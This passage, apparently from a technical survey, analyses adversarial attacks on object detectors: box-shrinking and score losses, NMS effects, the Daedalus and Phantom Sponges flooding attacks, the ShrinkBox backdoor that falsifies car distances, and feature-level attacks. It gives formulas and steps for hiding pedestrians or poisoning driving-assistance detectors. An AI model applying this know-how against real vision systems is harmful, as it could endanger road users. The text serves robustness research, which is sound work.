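H = IoU · (probability of "car") · objectness

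and minimises −log(1 − H) for the box with the largest H. The IoU serves mainly as a weight that concentrates the attack on boxes overlapping the target vehicle. If the gradient also passes through the IoU, the loss changes the size of the box, but not always downwards. A box that lies inside the vehicle's true box has a lower IoU when it shrinks, whereas a box that surrounds the true box has a lower IoU when it grows.

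Depatch, a patch attack, uses IoU only to help choose which box to attack, then minimises that box's objectness. Cao and colleagues warn that selecting boxes by IoU alone can waste effort, because the box with the highest IoU may already have low objectness. In their test of an IoU loss without a score term, described above, the IoU stalled at about 0.6. If only the box's size had changed, its sides would be 77% as long, which is not small enough to fail the usual IoU requirement.

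### Units and weights

The score term never exceeds 1, but the box term can be almost any size, depending on whether the coordinates are in pixels or fractions of the image. An attacker who adds the two has to account for the difference in scale.

Lian and colleagues' total loss is

L = L_obj + η · L_smooth + λ · L_box

L_obj is the average confidence, L_smooth keeps neighbouring pixels of the pattern similar, and the weights are η = 9 and λ = 0.01. Suppose the detector returns one box of 100 by 200 pixels with a confidence of 0.8, so L_obj is 0.8. With coordinates in pixels, L_box is 0.8 · (100 + 200) = 240. After weighting, it adds 2.4 to the loss, three times as much as the score term. With coordinates in fractions of an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the same box adds less than 0.004.

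The difference carries over to the gradients:

| | Pixels | Fractions of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted box term | 2.4 | 0.0038 |
| Push on the confidence logit | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Pull on t_w | 0.80 | 0.0013 |
| Pull on t_h | 1.60 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows use YOLOv3's exponential. The formula does not specify the unit, but a weight as small as 0.01 makes more sense with pixels, since with fractions the box term would have almost no effect.

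When w and h are measured in pixels, the box term also strengthens the attack on confidence. The derivative of L_obj + λ · L_box with respect to s is 1 + λ(w + h), which is 4 for the box in the example, 1.3 for a 10 by 20 pixel box, and 11 for a 400 by 600 pixel box. The loss therefore suppresses the scores of large boxes first, although the score term alone does not depend on box size.

This coupling is a drawback for an attacker who wants small boxes. Because the loss multiplies size by confidence, it falls to zero when the confidence does, whatever the size of the box. The gradient on the width also weakens with the confidence, and at 0.05 it is a sixteenth of what it was at 0.8. A box that the attack has pushed just below the detection threshold may therefore still be nearly full size. The ablation study by Lian and colleagues covers the smoothness loss and their way of combining several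 models, so it does not isolate the effect of the box loss.

Zheng and colleagues' loss keeps shrinking a box after its score has fallen, because it does not multiply the box's size by the confidence. They describe the loss as a weighted sum, but their formula gives the score term and the box term the same weight. Equal weights work only if the coordinates are fractions. For the box of 100 by 200 pixels, the squared score is 0.64, and the box term is about 0.47 in fractions but 300 in pixels. In pixels, the score term would barely affect the direction of the attack.

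Even when box width and height are measured as fractions of the image, the balance between the box term and the score term varies from one photograph to another. A face that fills most of a portrait has a box term above 1. For a face in a crowd whose box spans 2% of the image's width and 3% of its height, the term is only 0.05, so the attack acts almost entirely on that face's score.

### R-AP: attacking the offsets of proposals

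Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP), the attack on proposal networks mentioned earlier, in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. They reasoned that a detector can't recover from poor proposals, whatever second stage it uses.

R-AP attacks only positive proposals, those with an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.4. For each of them, it minimises

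log(s) + (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)²

Δx and Δy are the predicted corrections to the anchor's position, and Δw and Δh are the predicted corrections to its size. Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000 for all four, far larger than any correction the network would normally predict.

R-AP's large target pushes boxes to grow and to move towards the lower right. Faster R-CNN, like YOLOv3, computes the width from the exponential of its offset, so raising Δw makes the box wider. This ruins the boxes' shape, as Li and colleagues intended, but does not shrink them. An attacker who wanted small boxes would need negative targets for Δw and Δh.

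The box term also far outweighs the score term. The derivative of (Δw − τ)² is about −200,000, while the derivative of log(s) with respect to the score's logit is 1 − s, which is at most 0.6 for a positive proposal. R-AP rescales the combined gradient to a fixed length before each step, so the large box derivative doesn't make the steps bigger, but the score term has almost no effect on their direction. If the code follows the published formula, R-AP is close to a pure attack on box geometry.

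The length of the attack runs fits this reading. The algorithm stops after 210 iterations, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the image becomes too distorted. Li and colleagues report that every run went to the full 210, so some positive proposals must have survived almost to the end in every image. An effective attack on scores would probably have eliminated them sooner.

R-AP was still highly effective against detectors whose proposal network it had used. Li and colleagues tested it on 3,000 COCO images at two IoU requirements:

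| Faster R-CNN backbone | mAP at IoU 0.5, clean → attacked | mAP at IoU 0.7, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.2% → 5.1% | 47.3% → 3.1% |
| MobileNet | 47.1% → 11.0% | 32.6% → 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% → 10.5% | 49.4% → 6.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5% → 16.8% | 53.6% → 11.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8% → 17.3% | 54.5% → 10.6% |

Random noise lowered mAP by about one point at most. On clean images, the VGG16 model kept 80% of its mAP when the required overlap rose from 0.5 to 0.7, but on attacked images it kept only 61%. The other four models show the same pattern. The boxes that still counted as correct after the attack evidently fitted their objects less well than before, as expected from an attack on shape.

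R-AP was much less effective against a detector that was not used to generate the perturbations. The sum of the perturbations from all five proposal networks, at half strength, lowered R-FCN's mAP from 60.1% to 47.0%.

The 2018 experiments did not separate the two terms, but a later study did. Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, mainly propose a feature-level loss, and they also tested R-AP's score term and a new version of its shape term, alone and together. The new shape term is exp(−S), where S is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and the correct offsets. Minimising it drives the offsets away from the correct values in any direction. They made the perturbations on a proposal network with a VGG16 backbone and measured mAP on 1,000 COCO images:

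| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG16 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47% | 58% | 41% | 40% |
| Score term | 2% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Shape term | 2% | 22% | 29% | 27% |
| Both | 2% | 36% | 34% | 34% |

Either term alone is enough against the model that shares the attacked backbone. The shape term is more effective than the score term against the other models. Surprisingly, combining the two terms works no better than using the score term alone.

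The form of the shape term may explain this. The gradient of exp(−S) is, in magnitude, the gradient of S multiplied by exp(−S), which is already below 0.00005 when S reaches 10. Such a small gradient still works when the shape term is used alone, because the attack normalises the gradient and then keeps only its sign. When the shape term is combined with a score term of ordinary size, it contributes almost nothing. In the original R-AP the shape term would outweigh the score term, and here the reverse seems to happen, so neither version fairly tests the two terms in balance.

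In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) come closer to a balanced combination. They design clothing patterns that hide people from Faster R-CNN or make it mislabel them. Their loss on proposals adds a score term to s · ‖d − d_target‖₁, where d describes the box and d_target is a preset vector that shifts its centre and distorts its shape. After the first phase, they also attack the second stage's classifier and box corrections.

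They compared this joint attack with one on the classifier alone, using rendered people in 20 virtual scenes. The detector with a VGG16 backbone recognised 98% of standing people without the patterns, 18% under the classifier attack and 7% under the joint attack. With a ResNet-101 backbone, it recognised 99%, 30% and 11%. The joint attack was also stronger when people were walking or sitting. However, the joint attack adds attacks on both proposal scores and boxes, and the measure ignores IoU, so the gain may come from the scores, the boxes or both.

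### ShrinkBox: small boxes without low scores

None of these experiments shows how much harm a small box does when the detector still finds the object and labels it correctly. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) studied this case using a backdoor, as *BadDet+* did, rather than a perturbation computed for an image. Training on shrunken labels makes the detector draw boxes too small whenever a certain mark appears on a car. The results therefore show how small boxes affect a driver-assistance system, but not how easily a perturbation could produce them.

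The system under attack warns drivers of collisions using only a camera. A detector finds the cars, and a small network called DECADE estimates the distance to each from features such as the size of its box. A smaller box makes the car seem farther away. Shahzad and colleagues chose the new sizes so that each car would appear 5 metres too far away, slightly more than the average length of a car:

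1. Fit a curve d = k/h + c that predicts distance d from box height h, where k and c are constants.
2. Estimate the car's distance from its correct box and add 5 metres.
3. Solve the curve for the height that matches the new distance.
4. Reduce the width by the same percentage, and paste a picture of a Pokéball on the car as the mark.

If c were zero, the sides of the box around a car at 10 metres would have to shrink to 67% of their correct length, giving an IoU of 0.44 with the correct box. For a car at 60 metres, they would only have to shrink to 92%, giving an IoU of 0.85. Most of the shrunken boxes would therefore still meet an IoU requirement of 0.5. In one of Shahzad and colleagues' examples, a box lost 34% of its area, which leaves an IoU of 0.66, and the distance estimate was wrong by almost 8 metres.

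The researchers trained 54 poisoned versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Poisoning 4% of the eligible cars was enough to backdoor the medium-sized YOLOv9. When the mark was present, 96% of the predicted boxes that the researchers matched to tampered labels were closer in height to the tampered label than to the correct one. Larger models learned the backdoor more readily. With 1% poisoning, this share was 31.3% for the smallest YOLOv10 and 87.3% for the medium-sized one.

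The detectors' mAP stayed nearly the same with and without the mark, but Shahzad and colleagues had also shrunk the labels of the marked test images, so a shrunken prediction counted as correct. This imitates a buyer who tests a detector on data from the same poisoned source. With correct labels, mAP on COCO's stricter measure would have fallen. Even with the tampered labels, mAP stayed nearly the same only when at least about 5% of the eligible cars were poisoned. At 1%, the smallest YOLOv9 had learned the backdoor poorly, and its average precision for cars differed by 15.3 points between clean and marked images.

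DECADE's average error on marked cars rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. The highest errors came from a detector trained with half of the eligible cars poisoned, but poisoning 10% to 20% produced errors of about 5 metres in most models. On images without the mark, the distance estimates were about as accurate as with a clean detector.

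## How the two terms interact with duplicate removal

The detection threshold depends only on scores, while NMS also depends on box overlap. The score term and the box term therefore affect the final list differently and can work against each other.

### Three boxes on one object

Suppose a detector places three candidate boxes, A, B and C, on one object. Each measures 100 by 100 pixels, their centres lie 10 pixels apart in a row, and their scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The detection threshold and the IoU limit of NMS are both 0.5. Neighbouring boxes overlap by 9,000 square pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. A and C have an IoU of 0.67. NMS keeps A, which has the highest score, and deletes B and C as duplicates.

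If an attack shrinks each box around its own centre to 8 by 8 pixels and leaves the scores unchanged, neighbouring boxes are 2 pixels apart. Every IoU is 0, so NMS deletes nothing and the detector returns three objects instead of one. If the attack also pushes all three scores below 0.5, the threshold discards the boxes before NMS starts, and the detector returns no objects.

The boxes count as separate objects well before they stop touching. For two squares of side w whose centres lie a distance d apart in a row,

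IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

The IoU of two equal square boxes with side w, offset by d along one axis, falls below 0.5 when w is less than 3d. Boxes A and C are 20 pixels apart, so NMS keeps both as separate objects once their sides are shorter than 60 pixels. Neighbouring boxes are 10 pixels apart, so the limit for them is 30 pixels.

An attack that uses both terms can therefore pass through a stage in which it has made things worse for itself. As a simple case, let the logits of all three scores fall at the same speed as the size outputs t_w and t_h:

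| Fall in each output | Side of the boxes | Scores of A, B and C | Final detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 0.91, 0.83, 0.76 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 27 | 0.84, 0.71, 0.61 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 14 | 0.72, 0.55, 0.43 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 0.61, 0.42, 0.32 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 5 | 0.49, 0.31, 0.22 | 0 |

Real outputs do not fall at equal speeds, because the gradient on a box's size weakens as the box shrinks and the gradient on its score depends on the loss. But the boxes here separate after falling only 1.2, whereas the highest score must fall 2.9 to cross the threshold. If the attack runs out of steps or reaches its perturbation budget between those two points, it leaves more detections than it started with, because the box term has separated the boxes before the score term could suppress them.

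Shrinking separates only boxes whose centres differ, because two boxes of equal size with the same centre have an IoU of 1 however small they become. An attacker can therefore control the overlap between candidates through the choice of target box. If every candidate shrinks towards its own centre, their IoU with one another falls. If all the candidates on one object shrink towards the same point, they end up on top of one another, and NMS removes the duplicates as usual.

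How much the extra boxes matter depends on what the detector is for. A system that counts people would count three instead of one. A program that cuts faces out of photographs would get three crops of 8 by 8 pixels, which are probably no more useful than a missed detection.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) always keeps the highest-scoring box it receives, so an attacker who wants an empty list of detections cannot rely on NMS alone. At most, NMS can delete a person's box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring box on a neighbouring person.

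### Daedalus: the same box term with the score term reversed

Daedalus, an attack by Wang and colleagues, deliberately produces many small boxes. It shrinks boxes as a hiding attack might, but raises their scores instead of lowering them. It aims to make the output useless by filling it with false detections.

Wang and colleagues considered three losses. Let s_i be the confidence of box i, w_i and h_i its width and height, W and H those of the image, and d_ij the distance between the centres of boxes i and j. For one attacked class, the losses are

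f₁ = average over i of [ (s_i − 1)² + average over j of IoU_ij ]

f₂ = average over i of [ (s_i − 1)² + (w_i h_i / WH)² + average over j of 1/d_ij² ]

f₃ = average over i of [ (s_i − 1)² + (w_i h_i / WH)² ]

The first term is the same in all three losses and pulls every score towards 1, so that the boxes pass the threshold. The second term stops NMS from deleting the boxes afterwards, and it differs between the losses. f₁ lowers the overlap of each pair of boxes directly, f₂ shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart, and f₃ only shrinks them. If the attacker chooses several classes, the loss is the average over them.

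The first two losses need a calculation for every pair of boxes in a class. If all 10,647 of YOLOv3's candidate boxes belonged to one class, there would be about 57 million pairs. The distance term in f₂ also can move box centres only slightly in YOLOv3, because each centre has to stay inside its grid cell.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by attacking YOLOv3 on ten random COCO images. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the loss by at least a chosen fraction γ of its starting value. They call γ the confidence of the attack, which is unrelated to the detector's confidence scores.

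| Loss | Time per image | Success at γ = 0.5 | Success at γ = 0.7 | Success at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| f₂ | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| f₃ | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

They chose f₃ for the rest of the study because it was the fastest and had the highest success rates. The speed advantage is clear, but the success rates are harder to compare because each loss is measured against its own starting value. Lowering f₁ by 70% is a different task from lowering f₃ by 70%, and f₃ has no overlap term that could make it harder to reduce. With ten images, each success also changes the rate by 10 percentage points. The comparison shows that f₃ is the easiest loss to minimise, but not that it leaves the most boxes after NMS.

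With f₃, Daedalus overwhelmed the detector. At least 90% of the returned boxes were false positives even at γ = 0.1, and up to 99.9% were at high γ. The mAP of YOLOv3 fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero once γ exceeded 0.2. A false-positive rate is a poor measure of how crowded the output is, since nine false boxes beside one correct box already give 90%. But the number of boxes also rose sharply. YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes on 100 clean images and 286,469 on the altered versions. The average rose from about 8 boxes per image to 2,865, which is 27% of all the candidates.

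Wang and colleagues also varied the IoU limit of NMS from 0.5 to 0.95, and the false-positive rate stayed high throughout. But raising the limit makes NMS delete fewer boxes, so they tested only settings more lenient than the usual one. With a limit of 0.4, NMS would delete boxes with an IoU of 0.43, which is the overlap between neighbouring boxes in the three-box example when their sides are 25 pixels long. It would keep the 8-pixel boxes at any limit above zero, because they don't overlap at all.

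Soft-NMS, a variant of NMS that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, fails for the same reason. In its linear form, it multiplies a box's score by 1 − IoU for every higher-scoring box that overlaps it enough. Among the three original boxes, C's score falls from 0.85 to 0.28 because it overlaps A, and B's score falls even further, so both end up below the threshold. The 8-pixel boxes don't overlap one another, so they keep their full scores.

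Wang and colleagues tested the linear version of soft-NMS and a Gaussian version, in which the score falls along a smooth curve. Every box YOLOv3 returned was a false positive when the attack limited the number of changed pixels, and also when it limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, for every γ above 0.2. They used only one randomly chosen image, but others would probably give similar results, since soft-NMS also relies on overlap to recognise duplicates.

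### Phantom Sponges: more boxes to slow the detector down

A flood of small boxes also slows the detector. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried to slow a detector but let it keep finding most of the real objects, so that the operator would take longer to notice the attack. They computed a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every frame of a video.

YOLO computes the same number of candidates for every image of a given size, but how long NMS takes depends on what the image shows. For the three original boxes, NMS compares A with B and C, deletes both and stops after two comparisons. For the three shrunken boxes, it also compares B with C. With n boxes that don't overlap, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3,160 for 80 boxes and 184 million for 19,200.

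In the worst case, the number of comparisons in duplicate removal grows quadratically with the number of boxes, because each round removes at least one box and compares it with the rest at most once. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on processing time, also describes the growth as quadratic. Shapira and colleagues mistakenly describe it as factorial.

The loss that Shapira and colleagues minimise has three parts:

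L = λ₁ · L_count + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

- L_count adds up T − s over all candidates whose score s lies below the detection threshold T, and divides the sum by the total number of candidates.
- L_area is the average area of the candidates above the threshold, with width and height as fractions of the image size.
- L_keep is small when each object detected in the clean image still has a well-fitting box in the altered one.

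Unlike the score term in Daedalus, which pulls scores all the way to 1, L_count stops raising a box's score once it passes the threshold. This is enough to send the box to NMS, and the attack can use the rest of its budget on other boxes.

The main experiments used the small version of YOLOv5, with a detection threshold of 0.25, an IoU limit of 0.45 and "car" as the class of the false objects. Shapira and colleagues computed the perturbations from 1,500 driving images and tested them on 500 others:

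| Perturbation | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Smaller budget, with L_keep | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Larger budget, without L_keep | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

With L_keep, the perturbation mostly adds false objects near the sides of the frame, where driving images contain fewer real ones. Without L_keep, false objects appear everywhere, and most real objects no longer have a matching box.

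On 15 video clips, the stronger perturbation raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, lowering the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The survey distinguishes an increase in the number of operations from an increase in measured time. In the table, the stronger perturbation increased the number of candidates 240-fold but NMS time only 17-fold, and in the video test the whole pipeline took only about two and a half times as long. Graphics processors make many comparisons in parallel, which probably keeps much of the extra work from adding to the measured time.

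The attack's effect also depends on how NMS is implemented. The simplest version runs separately for each class, so false objects spread over many classes cause fewer comparisons than the same number all labeled as cars. A common shortcut shifts the boxes of each class to a separate region of coordinates, where they can't overlap those of other classes, then processes them all in one pass. Aiming the attack at one class made it much more effective against the simple version but made little difference against the shortcut.

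When two perturbations sent similar numbers of candidates to NMS, the one made with the area term, L_area, took longer to process, as expected if smaller boxes overlap less. But giving L_area too much weight reduced the number of candidates. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the attack could not shrink enough of the boxes. L_area includes only boxes above the threshold, so the easiest way to lower it may be to keep large boxes below the threshold, which conflicts with L_count's purpose of getting more boxes above it.

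### False boxes in a tracker

In a vehicle, the output of the detector often goes to a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames so that each car keeps one identity. One might hope that the tracker would ignore false boxes that don't move like real objects. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested this with YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 and four trackers: SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT. The attack maximises a ratio:

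L = Σ σ(c_i) · σ(p_i) / Σ [ σ(w_i) · σ(h_i) ]²

Here c_i is the confidence of box i, p_i is its class probability, and w_i and h_i are its predicted width and height. The ratio grows when scores rise or boxes shrink, so it combines the same two goals as Daedalus.

Wu and colleagues write that minimising the loss suppresses objects instead. The scores would fall, but the ratio also falls when the boxes grow. Larger boxes might suit a hiding attack better than smaller ones. If the three boxes in the earlier example grew to 200 by 200 pixels, their IoUs would rise to 0.90 and 0.82, and NMS would still reduce any surviving boxes to one detection, whereas up to three could remain if the boxes shrank.

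The researchers generated driving scenes on seven maps in CARLA, a simulator. The perturbation could change each colour value by up to 8, and the attack updated it once per frame over 300 frames. They measured the result with HOTA, the geometric mean of detection accuracy and the accuracy with which the tracker keeps identities. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53.45–56.19%, depending on the tracker, to 14.85–17.03%. The attack had little effect in the first few frames because the perturbation built up over time.

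A second measure, MOTA, is 1 minus the number of errors (missed objects, false detections and identity switches) per real object. Its worst value was −772.60%, or 8.7 errors per real object. At most one of these can be a miss, so at least 7.7 were false detections or identity switches.

The attack was less effective with YOLOv4, where HOTA fell to between 25.06% and 26.86%. Wu and colleagues observed many small false boxes from YOLOv3 but fewer and larger ones from YOLOv4. There may be fewer boxes partly because they are larger, since larger boxes overlap more and NMS deletes more of them. However, the experiment does not separate this from the attack having a weaker effect on YOLOv4's scores.

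They also tested one fixed perturbation for all frames, which was generally less effective. It mostly produced false birds on YOLOv3 and false chairs on YOLOv4. A system that tracks vehicles discards bird and chair boxes whatever their size, so an attacker targeting such a system would also have to control the predicted class.

### Does a localisation term help to hide objects?

Daedalus and related attacks need small boxes so that NMS will keep them. The benefit of shrinking boxes is less obvious for an attack that hides objects. If the score term succeeds, the box is already gone, and if it fails, the smaller box is still a detection. A localisation term could still help if it made the score term more effective, for instance by directing it at the right boxes.

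Cao and colleagues tried to achieve this in P3A, the method for printed patches they introduced together with their strict test for hidden pedestrians. Over the ten strongest candidates in each training image, they minimise

L = largest value of o · p · IoU

where o is objectness, p is the probability of "person", and IoU is measured against the largest person box in the image. They attack the largest because it usually belongs to the nearest person, whom a car most urgently needs to see.

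An ablation compared four losses on patches made with YOLOv3: IoU alone, IoU times class probability, IoU times objectness, and the full product. IoU alone did not help, consistent with the failed single-image attack described earlier. Combining IoU with a score improved average success against other detectors, and the full product worked best. These results show that the localisation loss needs a score term, but because no variant used the scores without IoU, they do not show whether a score loss also needs a localisation term.

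The comparison with T-SEA, the patch attack that minimises objectness, is a closer one. A P3A patch trained on YOLOv2 completely hid at least one person from YOLOv3 in 50.24% of images, against 36.16% for a T-SEA patch. P3A did better in 61 of the 64 pairings of eight training detectors with eight victims. But P3A also pads half of its training images so that people appear as small as they do in high-resolution driving scenes. Most of the test images came from such scenes, so the padding may account for part of the gain.

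On two datasets of lower resolution, where the padding should matter less, the results were mixed. P3A hid a person in more images than T-SEA in 11 of 16 comparisons and in fewer images in 5. In all five of those cases, it nevertheless lowered mAP further. The clearest example is the patch made on YOLOv3 and tested on people in COCO:

| Patch | mAP after the attack | Images with a completely hidden person |
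|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 47.77% | 38.88% |
| P3A | 24.27% | 31.62% |

The P3A patch did about twice as well by mAP but hid people in fewer images. We would expect this if the patch split or shifted detections without removing them.

Cao and colleagues found that the detector sometimes returned one box on a person's head and another over the patch and the lower body. They suspect that the patch resembled a head. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and the detector covers its upper and lower parts with two boxes of 100 by 140 pixels, each has an IoU of 0.47 with the true box. The two boxes don't overlap, so NMS keeps both. The mAP falls, although the detector still marks most of the person.

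The product allows this. If box A from the earlier example fits the object exactly, its product is 0.95. An 8 by 8 box inside the object, with the same score, has an IoU of 0.0064 and a product of about 0.006. The loss is then almost zero and does little to lower the score further, although the detector still returns the box. Because the product can become small without any score falling below the threshold, Cao and colleagues are only partly right that multiplying the factors suits their strict test, in which any overlap counts as a failure. In a sum such as Zheng and colleagues' loss, the score term continues to lower a box's score after the box has shrunk.

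*TriPatch* goes a step further and includes NMS in the loss. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combine three attack terms, along with a fourth that keeps the patch's colours printable and smooth:

- L_det is the average confidence of the "person" candidates above a threshold.
- L_iou is the average, over all pairs of such a candidate and a real person, of their IoU times the candidate's confidence.
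- L_nms is the average, over all pairs among the K most confident boxes, of φ(IoU_ij − τ) · c_i · c_j.

In the last term, c_i and c_j are the confidences of the two boxes, τ is the IoU threshold for NMS, and φ(u) = ln(1 + e^u) is a smooth, increasing function.

According to Yan and colleagues, L_nms spreads the boxes out or makes them overlap by more than the limit, so that they are more likely to suppress each other. These are opposite effects, and only the first follows from the formula. Since φ rises with the IoU, minimising L_nms lowers the overlap, and NMS then deletes fewer boxes. The three boxes make this concrete, with τ = 0.5:

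| State of the boxes | L_nms | Final detections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 1 |
| Shrunk to 8 by 8, same scores | 0.38 | 3 |
| Original size, all scores at 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |

Shrinking the boxes lowers the loss by almost half but triples the number of detections, while lowering the scores reduces the loss much further and hides the object. L_nms can therefore help hide people only through its factors c_i and c_j, which make it a second score term. To make the boxes suppress each other, the attacker would have to reward overlap, and the highest-scoring box would still remain.

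In an ablation with YOLOv5 on the INRIA pedestrian images, Yan and colleagues found that removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack. This doesn't show whether the overlap part of L_nms is useful, since removing the term also removes its effect on the scores. They measured the attack by mAP, which falls both when the detector misses people and when NMS leaves extra boxes, so the result would look much the same if L_nms increased the number of detections.

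With all its terms, *TriPatch* lowered YOLOv5's mAP to 6.19%, where the detector's output on clean images counts as 100%. T-SEA lowered it to 8.76%, and the patch of Thys and colleagues lowered it to 13.39%. The difference between *TriPatch* and T-SEA is small, and the colour term and the image variations used in training may explain some of it.

Neither study answers the question, because neither trains the same patch with and without a localisation term, at a fixed score loss, and checks whether any box still touches the person. The available results suggest that a localisation term helps lower mAP, but the evidence that it helps hide people completely is weaker and partly contradictory.

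### Detectors without NMS

DETR is no longer unusual in having no NMS. *TrackFlood* (2026), a study of attacks on tracking speed, describes two designs that avoid it. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still produce a dense grid of candidates, 8,400 for a 640 by 640 pixel image, but are trained to give only one candidate per object a high score. RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, has 300 slots that each output one box.

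Such a detector suppresses duplicates only through their scores. The three boxes might have scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.02 in the clean image, and the threshold would remove B and C whatever their sizes. Shrinking all three to 8 by 8 pixels would leave one small detection rather than three. The box term can still make a box fit its object poorly, but it no longer changes how many boxes the detector returns. An attacker who wants many false objects has to raise the score of each one, and can get at most 300 from RT-DETR.

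For a hiding attack, this removes one way the box term can backfire. The object may still be detected after the attack suppresses its only confident box, because altering the image changes all the scores, and another candidate or slot may then score high enough to count as a detection.

Patches made on detectors with NMS also work against RT-DETRv2, a later version of RT-DETR. Cao and colleagues' P3A patches, made on eight older detectors, completely hid at least one person in 34% to 46% of images, compared with 32% to 44% for T-SEA patches. P3A's rate was 2 to 9 percentage points higher for every training detector. Its advantage over T-SEA therefore does not depend on the attacked detector using NMS, although the padding may be a cause here too.

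Attacks on processing time lose more of their effect against detectors that do not remove duplicates, such as DETR. Extra boxes above the threshold change these detectors' output but not the amount of computation, so an attack like *Phantom Sponges* cannot slow them down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* also rejects the idea that an attacker could slow DETR by targeting the step that matches slots to objects, because that step normally runs only during training. *TrackFlood* instead sends the extra boxes on to the tracker, whose work still depends on how many detections it receives and how widely they are spread. This slows the tracker but leaves the detector's speed essentially unchanged.

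## How feature-level attacks work

In a feature-level attack, the attacker computes the loss from the detector's internal activations, before the head predicts any box, and so damages the information the head receives. The score and box terms, by contrast, both depend on the head, and heads vary widely between detectors, so a perturbation that works against one head may have little effect on another.

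### From clean activations to a loss

The attacker needs the parameters of some detector, though not necessarily the victim's, and then works as follows:

1. Choose one or more layers of the network.
2. Run the clean image x through the detector once and store the activations F_l(x) of each chosen layer l.
3. Run the altered image x′ and compare F_l(x′) with the stored values.
4. Change the pixels by one step of the gradient loop described earlier, with this comparison as the loss, and return to step 3.

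The simplest comparison is the squared distance. The attacker wants it to grow, so it carries a minus sign in a loss to be minimised:

L_dist = − Σ_l (1/N_l) · ‖F_l(x′) − F_l(x)‖²

N_l is the number of activations in layer l. To pull the activations towards a chosen pattern instead, such as the activations for an empty street, the attacker replaces F_l(x) with that pattern and drops the minus sign.

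In *TransRPN*, Li and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity, averaged over k layers:

L_cos = (1/k) · Σ_l [ F_l(x) · F_l(x′) ] / [ ‖F_l(x)‖ · ‖F_l(x′)‖ ]

The cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations equals 1 for an unchanged image and can fall to −1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with clean values (3, 4). If an attack weakens them to (0.3, 0.4), the squared distance is 20.25, but the cosine similarity is still 1 because the direction has not changed. If it turns them into (4, −3), the squared distance is 50 and the cosine similarity is 0. Weakening all activations by the same factor therefore does not change the cosine loss, although it might well hide an object.

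Both losses have zero gradient when x′ equals x, because the distance is at its minimum and the similarity at its maximum, so the attack has no direction to move in. Adding a little random noise first solves the problem. The published algorithm for *TransRPN* starts from the clean image. If the code does the same, only rounding errors can produce the first step. These errors may be enough, because the algorithm rescales the gradient and then keeps only its sign.

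### Large changes that the head ignores

Neither loss includes the detector's predictions, so an attack can greatly improve either loss without hiding any object. Suppose the head computes a box's logit as F₁ − 1 and ignores F₂. With the clean values (3, 4), the logit is 2 and the score is 0.88. Raising F₂ from 4 to 40 gives a squared distance of 1,296 but leaves the score at 0.88. Lowering F₁ from 3 to 0 cuts the score to 0.27 but gives a squared distance of only 9, so an attack that maximises plain distance would choose the change to F₂.

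The usual remedy is to give each activation F_j a weight w_j that is large where the object is:

L_w = − Σ_j w_j · ( F_j(x′) − F_j(x) )²

If w_j is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it, changes to the sky and the road are ignored. Published attacks use variants of this idea.

In *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022) design camouflage for a simulated car, so they know the car's exact outline. They compute an attention map by combining the activations, weighting each channel by how strongly it affects the highest detection score. The main part of their loss is the average attention inside the outline minus the average outside. For camouflage made on YOLOv3 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the success rate was 76.2% when they only suppressed attention on the car, 24.2% when they only raised it in the background,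 and 83.3% when they did both.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MFA* (short for Multi-layer Feature-aware Attack), weight each activation by its contribution to the detector's output. They filter the predictions with NMS, compare them with the true objects, and compute the gradient Δ of what remains with respect to the activations. The attack minimises

L_MFA = Σ | Δ_j · F_j |

over all activations in the chosen layers. If two activations both equal 4 and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.01, they add 2 and 0.04 to the loss, so the attack works mainly on the first. The absolute value has a drawback, however. Some activations lower the detection score, and shrinking their contribution to zero helps the detector.

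Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) needs neither an outline nor a gradient from the head to set its weights. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, exploit the fact that a detector's backbone responds most strongly where there are objects. They multiply the clean activations by a constant k, set to 3, and maximise
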